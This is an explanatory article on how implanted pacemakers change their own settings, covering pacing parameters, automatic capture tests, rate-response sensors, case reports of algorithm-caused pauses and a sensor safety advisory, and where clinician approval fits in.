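# Limits on autonomous changes to the settings of AI-driven implanted pacemakers

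## How a pacemaker's settings work and who changes them

A pacemaker is a small battery-powered implant that keeps the heart from beating too slowly. It senses the heart's own electrical activity and delivers a pulse when an expected beat does not come. In most models, one or two wires, called leads, run from the device under the collarbone through a vein into the heart; leadless models sit inside the heart. Stored values, called parameters or settings, control when the pulses come and how strong they are. The full set of values in a device at a given time is its programme.

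Doctors and their staff choose most of these values. Implanted pacemakers also adjust some of them by fixed rules, and researchers have built pacemakers that learn their timing by trial and error, though so far only in simulation. Both raise the question of how much an implanted device should change its settings before a clinician approves the change. The answer depends a good deal on what each setting does and what happens when it is wrong.

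### What the device senses and delivers

In a healthy heart, each beat begins in the right atrium, spreads across both upper chambers (the atria), pauses, and passes to the lower chambers (the ventricles), which pump blood to the lungs and the rest of the body. *Show, Don't Tell* (Komp, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) puts the pause at 150 to 250 milliseconds (ms) in a heart beating 60 times a minute. Disease can slow the source of the beat or block its passage to the ventricles, and the patient may then faint during ordinary activities. At minimum, a pacemaker must pace at a set lower rate when no natural beat arrives and never pace above a set upper rate. The first battery-powered model kept time with a metronome circuit.

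The three letters of a pacing mode give, in order, the chamber paced, the chamber sensed, and the response to a sensed beat. In VVI, the device paces and senses the ventricle, and inhibits (withholds) its pulse if a natural beat comes first. In DDD, the usual dual-chamber mode, it paces and senses both the atrium and the ventricle. A natural atrial beat also starts a countdown to a ventricular pulse, so that the ventricles follow the atria. A fourth letter, R, stands for rate response, which raises the pacing rate when a sensor detects signs that the patient is active.

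*Temporary pacing following cardiac surgery*, a guide for surgical teams, describes VVI as the safest backup but reports that DDD provides an extra 25% of heart output, because the atria contract before the ventricles. DDD seems to be the norm for permanent implants. Doctors chose it, with or without rate response, for 88% of the 173 patients in *Incidence and Predictors of Pacing-Induced Cardiomyopathy in Paced Patients Undergoing Attempted Left Bundle Branch Area Pacing*.

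Boston Scientific's *PACEMAKER System Specification* (2007), which the manufacturer released for teaching, lists some two dozen programmable parameters. The main ones are these:

| Parameter | What it governs | Factory value | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rate limit | Pacing rate when the heart produces no beats of its own | 60 a minute | 30–175 |
| Upper rate limit | Fastest rate at which ventricular pulses follow natural atrial beats | 120 a minute | 50–175 |
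| AV interval | Wait between an atrial beat and the ventricular pulse | 150 ms | 70–300 ms |
| Ventricular blanking period | Brief stretch with ventricular sensing off | 40 ms | 30–60 ms |
| Ventricular refractory period | Time after a ventricular beat when ventricular signals have no effect | 320 ms | 150–500 ms |
| Atrial refractory period after a ventricular beat | Time when atrial signals have no effect | 250 ms | 150–500 ms |
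| Pulse voltage | Strength of the pulse | 3.5 V | 0.5–7.0 V |
| Pulse width | Duration of the pulse | 0.4 ms | 0.05–1.9 ms |
| Sensitivity | Smallest signal that counts as a beat | 0.75 mV (atrium), 2.5 mV (ventricle) | 0.25–10 mV |

### One timing cycle

The training slides *Timing Cycles* give the formula that turns a rate into an interval:

interval in ms = 60,000 ÷ rate per minute

A lower rate limit of 60 beats per minute allows 1,000 ms for each cycle. In a patient whose heart produces no beats of its own, a DDD pacemaker with this limit and an AV interval of 150 ms paces the atrium at 0 ms. It waits 150 ms, senses no ventricular beat, and paces the ventricle. It then waits the remaining 850 ms and paces the atrium again. A natural beat during either wait would cancel the pending pulse and start the next wait early.

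An upper rate limit of 130 beats per minute means the device will leave at least about 462 ms between a ventricular beat and its next ventricular pulse. If the atria beat faster than this limit, as they might on a steep staircase, the ventricular pulses no longer follow every atrial beat. These settings are ordinary; in the series of 173 patients, the lower limit averaged 62 beats per minute, the upper limit 129, and the AV interval after a natural atrial beat 148 ms.

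Just after a beat or a pulse, the pacemaker has to ignore some signals. During the blanking period, sensing is off because the pulse can overwhelm the input amplifier. During the longer refractory period, the device still detects signals, but they don't trigger or cancel a pulse, because they come too early to be useful beats and may be stray activity from the other chamber.

The values constrain one another. With the factory settings, the atrial channel is refractory for the 150 ms of the AV interval and for 250 ms after the ventricular beat. Because these total 400 ms, the ventricles can follow the atria beat for beat only up to 150 beats a minute. A clinician might raise the upper limit to 160 to help a patient with complete heart block walk uphill. But at an atrial rate of 155, the beats come 387 ms apart, so every second one falls within the 400 ms and the device paces the ventricles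 at about 78. To reach 160, the clinician must also shorten the AV interval or the refractory period after the ventricular beat. Boston Scientific requires the programmer, the external computer with which clinicians read and set the device, to flag errors caused by interacting limits. A device that changed one of these values by itself would need to run the same check internally.

Even "lower rate" means different things in different designs. For a lower rate of 60 beats a minute, Komp and colleagues count 1,000 ms from one atrial beat to the next, whereas the Boston Scientific specification counts from the ventricular beat in dual-chamber modes. The case report *Rapid atrial pacing above the maximum sensor rate* gives an example of ventricular timing. With a lower rate of 60 and an AV interval of 250 ms, the device waits a fixed 750 ms after each ventricular beat before pacing the atria.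 If the patient's own conduction takes only 120 ms, the whole cycle shortens to 870 ms, and the device paces the atria at about 69 beats a minute although the stored lower rate is still 60. Anyone reviewing a log of automatic changes would need to know which beat the device times from.

### Pulse strength and pacemaker dependence

A pulse is useful only if it makes the heart muscle contract, which is called capture. The smallest pulse that does so reliably is the capture threshold. To find it, staff run a test in which the programmer lowers the pulse's voltage or width by one step about every four beats. The operator stops the test on seeing a pulse fail to capture. Some devices measure the threshold automatically and may reset the voltage, which is called capture management.

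If the sensitivity setting is wrong, the device can count other electrical signals as heartbeats (oversensing) and withhold pulses that the patient needs.

Either fault matters more in patients who are pacemaker-dependent, meaning they have no adequate heartbeat of their own. In *Prognosis of pacing-dependent patients with cardiovascular implantable electronic devices*, Grimm, Erdmann and colleagues (2024) tested for dependence by lowering the pacing rate to 30 beats a minute for at least 10 seconds, or by briefly inhibiting pacing. They counted patients as dependent if their hearts did not then beat on their own at 30 beats a minute or more. At their German clinic, 130 of 786 patients (17%) with pacemakers or implanted defibrillators met this definition. The original diagnosis was a poor guide to dependence, since only 39% of the 244 patients who had received a device for second- or third-degree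 block between the atria and ventricles were dependent.

Other groups test for pacemaker dependency differently. The systematic review *Pacemaker Dependency after Cardiac Surgery* found that some studies lowered the pacing rate to 30 beats per minute and others to 40, with observation times from 10 to 30 seconds. A safety rule that treats dependent patients separately, for example by barring automatic voltage reductions, would first have to specify the test for dependency.

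### Three levels of decision

The word "autonomous" tends to obscure the differences between three levels of decision in a pacemaker. The lowest is whether to pace a given beat. According to Komp and colleagues, a dual-chamber pacemaker paces the atrium, paces the ventricle or does nothing at every tick of its clock. At 60 beats a minute, it completes 86,400 cycles a day without a clinician approving any of them.

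A pacemaker can change a parameter within a range. In Boston Scientific's description of a dynamic AV interval, the device calculates a new interval for each beat by multiplying the length of the previous cycle by a stored factor, and keeps the result between a programmed minimum and maximum. If a clinician chooses these bounds, they form a clinician-set range. The Micra AV, a leadless pacemaker, can also change its mode, switching to VVI at 40 beats a minute while the patient's own conduction is intact. An expert panel suggests that clinicians leave this feature off in permanent block and turn it on in intermittent block (*Strategies to improve atrioventricular synchrony in patients with a Micra AV leadless pacemaker*). The clinician approves the rule for the patient, and the device then applies it without further approval.

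The highest level is changing the range itself or the algorithm. A clinician does this by widening the bounds on the AV interval, and a manufacturer does it by issuing a software update that alters the rule for moving the interval. A learning controller can also change its own algorithm. The simulated pacemaker of Komp and colleagues selects only among the same three actions at each tick, but its training alters the rule by which it selects them. If a device like that kept learning after implantation, its algorithm would keep changing while an observer saw only ordinary pacing. Arguments about clinicians' approval concern ranges, algorithms and the parameters that move within those ranges, not individual beats.

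### Who changes the settings today

A pacemaker leaves the factory with standard settings, which a physician replaces at implantation. According to Boston Scientific, nurses or technicians typically do the follow-up under a physician's supervision. They connect to the pacemaker by holding the programmer's wand within about 5 cm of it or by using another wireless link. They then read its measurements, change settings as needed, and verify the new values in a report of the session's net changes. The baseline programme is the last programme that a clinician approved for the patient.

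Manufacturers can also change how pacemakers behave, by revising the rule-based algorithms from one version of a device to the next, as Komp, Boggaram and colleagues (2025) describe in *Strategies and Considerations for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Programming Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*. Changes through either the clinic or the manufacturer are slow. A patient whose rate response is too sluggish must wait for the next visit, and clinicians often use standardised settings that may be less than optimal for some patients, perhaps most. A learning device appeals to Komp, Boggaram and colleagues because it would adjust its settings without waiting for the clinic or the manufacturer. Their complaint about waiting is fair, but it supports more frequent adjustment and doesn't settle whether the device should make the adjustments unsupervised. They also warn that unconstrained experiments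 with settings could harm patients.

Remote monitoring has so far sped up the flow of information more than it has sped up changes to settings. Devices send measurements and alerts to the clinic between visits, in volumes that Antoun, Alkhayer and colleagues (2025) call a "data deluge" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*. The data goes mostly from the patient to the clinic. Remote reprogramming, in which a clinician changes a setting from a distance, is a separate function.

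Changes made at a clinic visit have a human in the loop, because a person must approve each change before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the change takes effect first, and a person can see and reverse it afterwards. With the human out of the loop, nobody reviews the individual change. The dynamic AV interval changes this way from beat to beat, within bounds that a person chose.

Having a person "on the loop" can do little to protect patients if the review comes late. Suppose a device lowers its pulse voltage and the clinic reads the log three months later. The clinic can still reverse the change, but this won't help a pacemaker-dependent patient who lost capture, meaning the pulses no longer triggered heartbeats, the day after the voltage was lowered.

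### What "AI-driven" covers in late 2026

Most artificial intelligence used with implanted heart devices sorts their recordings or predicts events from them. Antoun and colleagues report that a deep-learning filter for Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which record the rhythm and do not pace, cut alerts needing no action by 58%. In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared cloud software from the company Implicity that filters the alerts left over after the manufacturers' own filters. Hodson (2026), in *Implicity ILR ECG Analyzer Receives FDA Clearance*, reports that it cuts false alarms by up to 76%. Some triage systems pass "safe" transmissions without any human reading them. A missed alert can hurt a patient, but these systems do not change the programme in the device.

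The label "AI" is not applied reliably. Researchers in Leeds and Grenoble built a tool that estimates how much battery power each pacemaker function uses, so that doctors, who make every change, can switch off the ones a patient does not need. The University of Leeds' *Predicting and lengthening pacemaker battery life* calls the tool an algorithm, while ICT&Health's *AI algorithm extends pacemaker lifespan* (2025) calls it "AI-powered".

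With reinforcement learning, a pacemaker could programme itself by learning through trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Antoun and colleagues describe the method as "still theoretical" in implants, though their literature search ended in January 2025. Abbott and BIOTRONIK have newer leadless pacemakers, but neither company advertises learning. *Abbott Pacemaker Receives FDA Approval* (Hodson, 2026) describes the model approved in September 2026 as a shorter device, 32.5 mm against 38.0 mm, for a system in which two implants communicate beat by beat. BIOTRONIK promotes its LivIQ pacemaker, now in a pivotal human trial, for sensing the atrium from a distance.

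The *Clinical Investigation Plan* (2025) for the RSA-PACE trial describes a less conventional device, a temporary external pacemaker for heart-failure patients recovering from bypass surgery. It typically paces up to 6 beats a minute faster than its median rate as the patient breathes in and 6 slower as the patient breathes out, with a maximum of around 126 beats a minute. This is an elaborate form of rule-based pacing, since the rate follows the breathing signal within set limits. Ceryx Medical, the company sponsoring the trial, hopes to build the function into permanent implants later.

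No implanted pacemaker, on the market or in a human trial, is publicly known to learn its own pacing settings. The evidence is partly a lack of reports, and announcements promoting a smaller case or a better sensor might not mention a software change. Still, a pacemaker that rewrote its own rules inside patients would be new, and its makers would have good reason to advertise it.

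## Automatic adjustment of pacing output

An implanted pacemaker gets very fast feedback on its pulse voltage. It can lower the voltage, check within a tenth of a second whether the heart still responds, and raise it again. Kam (2004), in *Automatic Capture Verification in Pacemakers (Autocapture)*, traces the first commercial routine of this kind to St. Jude Medical, whose AutoCapture is now an Abbott product. The routine was meant to protect against an unexpected rise in the capture threshold, extend battery life and reduce doctors' work.

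### What a lower voltage saves

The energy of one pulse is roughly

E = V²t / R

where V is the voltage, t the pulse width and R the electrical resistance of the lead and the tissue it touches. Doubling the voltage therefore quadruples the energy, as Boston Scientific's *Reference Guide* for its pacemakers points out, while doubling the width only doubles it.

*Performance of automatic capture confirmation algorithm in a large cohort* (Bernabei, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) reports an average threshold close to 0.75 V in 615 patients. For a patient with a threshold of 0.75 V, a routine that sets the output to twice the threshold will pace at 1.5 V. With a pulse width of 0.4 ms and a resistance of 500 ohms, each pulse uses 1.8 microjoules. At a fixed 3.5 V, a common factory setting, each pulse uses 9.8 microjoules, or about 5.4 times as much (3.5² ÷ 1.5²).

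Battery life increases by much less than that factor, because the battery also powers sensing, timing and radio. The comparison also overstates the automatic routine's advantage. Boston Scientific advises clinicians who set a fixed voltage to choose at least twice the threshold, which also gives 1.5 V. Compared with that setting, the routine saves energy only if it can safely use a narrower margin, or if the threshold falls between visits.

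It is hard to determine how much capture management extends battery life. *Advancements in BATTERY longevity of cardiac implantable electronic devices from real‐world data* reports that pacemakers lasted an average of 96, 108 and 105 months in three periods, but it does not separate the effect of capture management from that of other changes in the devices. *Cardiac implantable electronic devices’ longevity*, a modelling study with 100,000 simulated patients, found that checking capture at every beat saved energy in one part of the survival curve and used more energy in the other. Bernabei and colleagues expect the largest savings in patients with thresholds above 1.5 V, for whom an ordinary margin would require a voltage-doubling circuit, but most of their patients had thresholds well below that.

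### One automatic test

Boston Scientific's routine for the right ventricle runs every 21 hours. Since that is three hours short of a day, the test comes three hours earlier each time, and in a week it samples the whole daily cycle. This is useful because thresholds vary with the time of day. The test goes as follows:

1. The device shortens the AV interval to 60 ms after a paced atrial beat, or 30 ms after a natural one, so that its pulse reaches the ventricle before any beat conducted from the atria.
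2. It starts at 3.5 V and goes down by 0.1 V after every three captured beats. About 70 ms after each test pulse it sends a backup pulse of 3.5 to 5.0 V, so that a failed test pulse should not cost the patient a heartbeat.
3. After each test pulse it looks for the evoked response, the electrical signal that heart muscle gives off when a pulse activates it. Once that signal goes missing repeatedly, the device records the last voltage that captured consistently as the threshold.
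4. It sets the output 0.5 V above the threshold, but never below 0.7 V or above 3.5 V.

For a threshold of 0.8 V, the descent takes at least 84 beats, or nearly a minute and a half at 60 beats a minute. Between tests, the device checks every beat and sends a backup pulse if one fails. If two beats out of four fail, it stops fine-tuning and paces at twice the last threshold, with a minimum of 3.5 V and a maximum of 5.0 V. This uses more battery power to keep the patient safe. The device repeats the test every hour and raises an alert after four days without a successful result.

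The third step is the difficult one, because a pulse leaves some charge on the electrode that the device can mistake for the heart's response. To separate the two, MicroPort's device calibrates before each search (MicroPort, 2022). It sends three pulses at 4 V and three at 2 V, and measures the signal in the 64 ms after each. The leftover charge is smaller at the lower voltage, while the muscle's response stays much the same, so the device can estimate how much of the signal comes from each. A natural beat that coincides with the pulse can still confuse the result, so manufacturers add checks for that.

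### How manufacturers differ

The margins vary a good deal. Bernabei and colleagues describe Abbott's routine, and *Automatic capture management may cause unnecessary battery depletion in selective his‐bundle pacing* gives Medtronic's margins. Johnsrude and Lau (2019) give the usual time of Medtronic's test in *A Cautionary Tale on Atrial Capture Management, Biventricular Pacing, and Recurrent Asystole*, which describes one of the company's CRT pacemakers.

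| Routine | When it tests | Output it sets | Backup pulse | Result for a 0.75 V threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott, ventricle | Every 8 hours, or sooner if capture seems lost | Threshold + 0.25 V | 5 V, within 100 ms of any failed pulse | 1.0 V |
| Boston Scientific, right ventricle | Every 21 hours, or sooner if capture is lost | Threshold + 0.5 V | 3.5–5.0 V, about 70 ms after any failed pulse | 1.25 V |
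| Boston Scientific, atrium | Every 21 hours | Threshold × 2 | None | 2.0 V (the minimum) |
| Medtronic, ventricle | Around 1 a.m. in the CRT model | Threshold × 1.5 or × 2 | During tests | 1.1 or 1.5 V |

Abbott and Boston Scientific can use thin margins in the ventricle because their devices verify each beat. Boston Scientific's atrial routine has no such check, so it errs toward higher voltage. It sets the output to twice the highest threshold from the last seven successful tests, so a single high reading raises the output immediately but a single low reading doesn't lower it. A false high reading wastes some battery for about a week, which is much less harmful than pacing too weakly after a false low one.

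Clinicians can also set most devices to measure the threshold without adjusting the output. Medtronic calls the two options "monitor" and "adaptive"; Boston Scientific calls them "Daily Trend" and "Auto". With monitoring only, a clinician still decides the voltage, but the device runs the test on its own schedule. Foo and Stiles (2019) stress this point in *Contemplating the Need to Advance Cardiac Device Algorithms*, because some tests temporarily change how the device paces. In Boston Scientific's CRT devices, the atrial test suspends two-ventricle pacing even when the clinician has chosen to monitor only.

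The routine can also turn on without anyone deciding to activate it. According to Medtronic's *Azure MRI SureScan / Astra MRI SureScan Reference Manual*, those pacemakers activate capture management automatically at the end of a 30-minute setup period that starts when the surgeon implants the device.

### Accuracy and failures

The best recent figures on accuracy come from Bernabei and colleagues, some of whom work for Abbott. Staff at one Pennsylvania hospital activated AutoCapture in 622 of 644 patients. Of the other 22, two had failed the setup test and 20 had not had one. The automatic threshold was within 0.25 V of the manual one in 600 of 615 patients (97.6%). In the other 15, the difference was larger than the routine's safety margin. If the automatic threshold is lower than the manual one in such a patient, the beat-by-beat check and the backup pulse have to keep the heart beating.

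The researchers saw no complications from AutoCapture during up to two years of follow-up, but they did not collect clinical follow-up data systematically, so they could have missed some. Even zero complications in 619 patients would be compatible with a true complication rate of about 1 in 200.

A device can also correctly report capture when its pulses miss the tissue they were meant to stimulate. *AutoCapture Algorithm Validation in Permanent Left Bundle Area Pacing*, a pilot study by Choudhury and Bera, covered 21 patients with leads placed near the left bundle branch, part of the heart's own wiring, so that each pulse would spread through the ventricles quickly. In two patients, the pulses no longer captured the bundle, but the device continued to report capture because they still activated the surrounding muscle. A 3 V pulse captured the bundle again in one of the two, but the routine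 would not raise the output that far because it already detected capture.

When a pacemaker paces the His bundle, the ventricles respond later than the algorithm is designed for. A Medtronic device may therefore classify successful capture as failure and raise the voltage, draining the battery.

Serious harm seems to be rare, but it can occur even when the hardware works properly. *Automated capture management failure leading to ventricular fibrillation* (Shrestha, Shtembari and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-year-old pacemaker-dependent woman with a Medtronic CRT defibrillator, which paces and can also deliver shocks. Her leads were sound. During ventricular threshold tests, some pulses failed to capture and the device did not detect the failure. Despite the backup pulses, the resulting pauses set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, three times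 in four weeks. The defibrillator ended each episode with a shock. Her doctors switched capture management off and saw no further episodes during her hospital stay, though they had also started her on an antiarrhythmic drug.

Case reports like this one can't show how often such events happen, because nobody knows how many go unrecorded. Her device stored the electrical signals around each episode and rescued her. An ordinary pacemaker can't deliver a shock, and if its test triggered the same arrhythmia, the patient might die without anyone suspecting the test.

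### The case of the nightly pauses

Johnsrude and Lau's patient was a 25-year-old man born with a severe heart defect. Surgery at age five had left him with complete block between the atria and the ventricles, and he had become pacemaker-dependent, with only an intermittent rhythm of his own. His leads ran to the outer surface of the heart. Such leads tend to fail more often than those inside the veins, and he had already needed several open-chest operations to revise them.

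Three years before the admission that exposed the problem, surgeons gave the patient a Medtronic Consulta CRT pacemaker, partly so that he would have a spare ventricular lead. They put a new lead on the left ventricle and kept a ten-year-old one on the right, which still captured at 1.5 V. About a year later, the old lead's threshold and resistance rose sharply. The device had no option to disconnect the lead completely, so his clinicians reduced its output to 0.5 V for 0.03 ms, which is 1/120 of the energy of a 1.5 V, 0.4 ms pulse through the same resistance. They also set the lead's sensitivity as low as possible to keep stray signals from inhibiting pacing. From then on, the left lead paced the ventricles, and an ultrasound scan showed that his heart was still pumping well.

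A 25-year-old man went into hospital for a heart catheterisation and stayed for a neurological assessment of unexplained "spells". That night a continuous heart monitor recorded several periods of 10 to 12 seconds without a ventricular beat.

His doctors at first wrongly suspected that his only working ventricular lead was failing, because the device had logged a possible high threshold on the left lead and had been unable to measure that threshold for seven days. They raised the lead's output, moved him to intensive care and prepared for another open-chest operation. The pauses came back overnight, but stopped when the doctors switched the device to VOO, a mode that paces the ventricle at a fixed rate regardless of what the device senses.

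This was consistent with oversensing, which cannot inhibit pacing in VOO. But VOO also prevents the atrial capture test, which runs only in DDD or DDDR mode, and the patient's atrial capture management was set to "adaptive". The test ran at around 1 a.m. In patients with heart block, it sends an early pulse to the atrium and checks when the next natural atrial beat comes. A pulse that captures resets the heart's natural rhythm and delays that beat, so a beat that comes on its old schedule shows that the pulse failed to capture. During the test, the Consulta paces only the right ventricle instead of both, to pick up the small atrial signals more reliably. In this man, every ventricular pulse therefore went down the failed lead.

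Johnsrude and Lau found the switch to right-sided pacing in the manufacturer's manual. They put the device back into DDD, turned off only the atrial test, and saw no pauses in five days of monitoring. Normal sensing was on again, so this is evidence against oversensing. They had also changed the left lead's pacing configuration, but a higher output on that lead had not stopped the pauses earlier, so the test remains by far the most likely cause. The neurologists had attributed the spells to his existing brain disease and seizures, and the pauses were discovered by chance.

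Each decision made sense by itself. Keeping the old right lead spared the patient part of an operation, and turning it down after it failed saved battery and reduced the risk of oversensing. Testing at night measures the threshold near its daily peak. Pacing only the right ventricle briefly is usually tolerable if the right lead works. Adjusting the atrial output automatically was probably the weakest choice, because the device paced his atrium for only 13% of beats and so had little energy to save. Even so, few clinicians would expect an atrial test to stop ventricular pacing.

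Routine checks were unlikely to find the fault because the pauses came while he slept, and a clinic visit tests the leads by day, one at a time. A check on the morning after the first pauses still showed the left lead capturing at 0.875 V and the right lead failing at every output, as was already known. Only a recording of the heartbeat during the test could show the effect of the combination, and doctors do not routinely order portable recordings for patients without suspicious symptoms or device readings. He may have had these pauses for many months. After learning of the mechanism, doctors at the same hospital found it in an older adult whose leads ran through the veins, again during monitoring for something else.

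A clinician-set voltage range would not have protected either patient. The danger came from a temporary switch in where the device paced during the test, which could happen even with the atrial output within sensible limits. Returning to the baseline programme would not have helped either, since the young man's baseline programme already contained the fatal combination of a disabled right lead and an active atrial test. The device could detect within a beat whether atrial pacing had worked, but that measurement depended on an assumption about a lead in a different chamber.

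### Would the proposed software fixes have worked?

In an editorial on the case, Patel and Tanel suggest two changes to the programmer. The first is a warning, shown when a clinician turns on atrial capture management, that the test will pace through the right lead alone. The second is a hard stop that would prevent the clinician from turning the right lead off, or setting its output too low to capture, while atrial capture management is on.

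The warning might have come at the wrong time. If the clinicians turned on the atrial routine soon after implantation, the right lead was still working, and they could reasonably have dismissed the message. The warning would have needed to appear again a year later, when they turned the lead down. If a device activates the routine by itself, there may be nobody at the programmer to read a warning. A warning would at least address a gap in knowledge, since an informal survey by Foo and Stiles in New Zealand found uneven awareness of the issue.

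The hard stop would very likely have worked here. Software can easily recognise a setting of 0.5 V for 0.03 ms on a lead with a high threshold, and the clinicians would have had to turn off the atrial test before saving that setting, with little disadvantage to the patient. But the rule only detects leads that someone has disabled, so it would miss one that has failed. If the clinicians had left the right lead at 3.5 V, the programmer would have accepted the setting, and the lead still would not have captured. The rule would also miss a lead that breaks between visits, when no one is programming the device.

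The pacemaker could cover those cases itself by confirming before the test that the right ventricular lead captures, and by stopping the test at the first missing ventricular beat. Boston Scientific's guide states that its atrial routine needs a functional right ventricular lead, but a clinician would have to remember this if the lead failed years later.

Sprenkeler, Hersbach and colleagues (2025) note in *Ventricular fibrillation induced by atrial threshold search* that Medtronic has since removed the switch from newer devices, which keep pacing both ventricles during the atrial test. Their patient had an older model and went into ventricular fibrillation directly after such a test, although his right lead was pacing. They suspect that the sudden change in the path of activation through the ventricles caused it. If they are right, checking the lead would not have prevented the arrhythmia,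 but the newer design might have.

Even continuous two-ventricle pacing depends partly on the right lead. Foo and Stiles point out that most CRT devices time the left ventricular pulse from what they sense on the right, so electrical noise from a failing right lead could still disturb pacing during a test. They consider it best practice to turn off all automatic threshold tests once that lead begins to fail. Knilans, in another editorial on the case, thinks manufacturers should ship most such algorithms switched off. For devices already in patients, Johnsrude and Lau recommend watching the right lead closely and considering periodic portable recordings. A 24-hour recording would have been enough in this case because the pauses came every night, but a rarer fault would need a longer one.

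## Automatic adjustment of heart rate and timing

Pacemakers also adjust their pacing rate and the delay between the atrial and ventricular beats. Neither setting has a quick test like the one for capture. If the pacing rate is ten beats per minute too slow, the heart's electrical signals look normal, but the patient tires sooner on the stairs and may attribute that to age. The automatic routines therefore rely on what the device can measure, mainly movement, breathing and the heart's own conduction.

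### From a sensor to a pacing rate

A healthy heart speeds up during exertion. Doctors call a failure to do so chronotropic incompetence, and a pacemaker's rate response feature is meant to compensate by adding beats. Komp, Boggaram and colleagues give a common definition, in which the patient has symptoms such as fatigue and can't reach 80–85% of a predicted maximum heart rate, calculated as 220 minus the patient's age. For an 80-year-old, the predicted maximum is 140 beats a minute, so the cut-off is between 112 and 119.

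The simplest sensor is an accelerometer, a crystal that produces a voltage when the patient moves. It reacts within seconds, but to movement rather than effort, so it can register a bumpy bus ride as walking and stationary cycling as rest. The case report *Pacemaker-Mediated Tachycardia* notes that some patients with only this sensor complain of fatigue during exercise because their heart rate doesn't rise enough.

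A second type estimates minute ventilation, the volume of air that the patient breathes in a minute. In Boston Scientific's (2017) design, the pacemaker sends a current from a ring on the lead to its own case about every 50 ms and measures the resulting voltage. The current is too weak to stimulate the heart. Air conducts electricity poorly, so the chest's electrical impedance (its resistance to this current) rises as the patient breathes in and falls as they breathe out. The review *Rate-Responsive Cardiac Pacing* finds that minute ventilation tracks heart rate well in people whose natural pacemaker works. However, a change of posture can also alter the reading.

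BIOTRONIK's Closed Loop Stimulation measures impedance too, but close to the lead tip in the right ventricle while the muscle contracts. The signal changes with the force of contraction, which rises during both stress and exercise. The device can therefore pace the heart faster during an argument, even if the patient is sitting still.

Many pacemakers combine movement and breathing signals. According to Komp, Boggaram and colleagues, the accelerometer detects the first movement and the breathing signal confirms that the patient is exerting themselves.

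The device then converts the signal into a rate. Suppose a clinician sets a lower rate of 60, a rate of 95 for everyday activity and a sensor-driven maximum of 130. On an invented activity scale *a*, with everyday activity at 30 and hard exertion at 70, the curve could be:

rate = 60 + 1.75 × (a − 10), for a from 10 to 30

rate = 95 + 0.875 × (a − 30), for a from 30 to 70

| Activity signal | Pacing rate per minute |
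|---|---|
| 10 or less | 60 |
| 20 (slow walk) | 78 |
| 30 (everyday activity) | 95 |
| 50 (climbing stairs) | 113 |
| 70 or more | 130 |

The pacemaker does not raise the rate above 130 beats per minute, however much the patient moves. Devices also limit how quickly the rate rises and falls, so it does not drop from 113 to 60 within a beat when a patient stops halfway up the stairs.

### Retuning the curve

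The right curve differs between patients. A frail patient who shuffles may produce a signal of 12 while working hard. Clinicians can change the sensor's sensitivity, the slope and the maximum, sometimes after watching the patient on a treadmill.

Some devices also adjust the curve automatically. Medtronic's Rate Profile Optimization records how much time the sensor-driven rate spends in different bands. Each day it compares that record with a target profile and moves the activity levels that correspond to the everyday and maximum rates. If it moved the everyday level in the example from 30 to 25, the same slow walk would produce 83 beats a minute instead of 78. The lower and upper limits would stay as the clinician set them, so a reviewer who checked only the limits would miss the change.

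The target is a guess about how an active person's heart rate should be distributed over the day. The rule cannot distinguish a patient who is under-paced from one who is ill, so a simple version would go wrong if a patient spent three weeks in bed with pneumonia. The record would show too little time at 95 beats per minute, and the rule would treat the response curve as too flat and steepen it. Once out of bed, the patient would have a racing heart just from walking to the bathroom. Long-term averages slow this kind of drift, and the upper limit caps it.

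Boston Scientific's RightRate feature automatically calibrates its breathing sensor by setting the reference level from which the device measures heavier breathing. It does not change the response the clinician chose.

Neither routine waits for a clinic visit, but neither uses any information about whether the patient feels better.

### A breathing sensor that stopped pacing

In December 2017 Boston Scientific warned doctors that the breathing sensor in several of its pacemaker families could make the device withhold pacing. The sensor uses a current to measure impedance, and the pacemaker normally filters that current out. If the connection between lead and pacemaker became intermittent, the impedance jumped and the current could show up in the channels that sense heartbeats. In the atrial channel, this oversensing usually caused an unnecessary change of pacing mode. In the ventricular channel,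 the device counted the current as natural beats and stopped pacing, and some pacemaker-dependent patients fainted and hurt themselves.

The MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, counted 184 reported events worldwide, or 0.05% of sales, in *Pacemakers and CRT-P* (2018). Of these, 31 involved serious injury or death, a category that included dizziness, fainting and falls. The true number of events is unknown because patients who feel nothing have no reason to report one.

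The fault depended heavily on who made the patient's leads. Over 60% of the reports concerned Medtronic or Abbott leads, although only about 12% of the affected models had them. A device with one of those leads was therefore about eleven times as likely to appear in a report as one with other leads. All the leads met the connector standard, but Boston Scientific found small differences in the surface finish of the connecting ring and in how far it could move. The company estimated the chance of injury over five years at 1 in 2,000 with the Medtronic and Abbott leads and 1 in 33,333 with its own.

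The MHRA warned that the sensor carried the same risk in its "Passive" setting, in which it measures and records breathing without changing the pacing rate, so turning off rate response was not enough. Clinicians had to switch the sensor fully off in every pacemaker-dependent patient and reassess patients whose dependence was uncertain. They could use the accelerometer for rate response instead.

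This failure occurred because the sensor's measurement process interfered with the sensing of heartbeats. Limits on the pacing rate could not have prevented it, since the sensor never indicated a dangerous rate. As with the atrial capture test that stopped ventricular pacing, the danger came from a connection between two functions that a clinician would think of as separate.

Boston Scientific later added a Signal Artifact Monitor, which looks for traces of the measuring current in the recorded heart signals. According to the company's notice *Software Update Available for Pacemakers*, the monitor comes on automatically whenever the breathing sensor is enabled. If it finds any traces, it takes about one second to either switch the breathing measurement to the right ventricular lead or disable the sensor. That is roughly one heartbeat at 60 beats a minute, much shorter than a pause that would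 cause fainting.

The monitor changes a setting without a clinician's approval, but it only removes an optional function. The patient may lose some rate response and feel sluggish. Boston Scientific's *LATITUDE™ NXT 6.1 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that, from July 2019, the company's remote monitoring system could send the clinic a yellow alert when the monitor made this change. A clinician can then look for the faulty connection, which the software cannot repair.

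### Searching for the patient's own conduction

Pacing the right ventricle for years raises the risk of heart failure and atrial fibrillation, a rapid, irregular rhythm of the atria. If a patient's own signals still reach the ventricles, even slowly or only on some days, it is usually better to let them trigger the heartbeat. Many dual-chamber pacemakers therefore lengthen the AV interval from time to time to check whether the ventricles beat without pacing.

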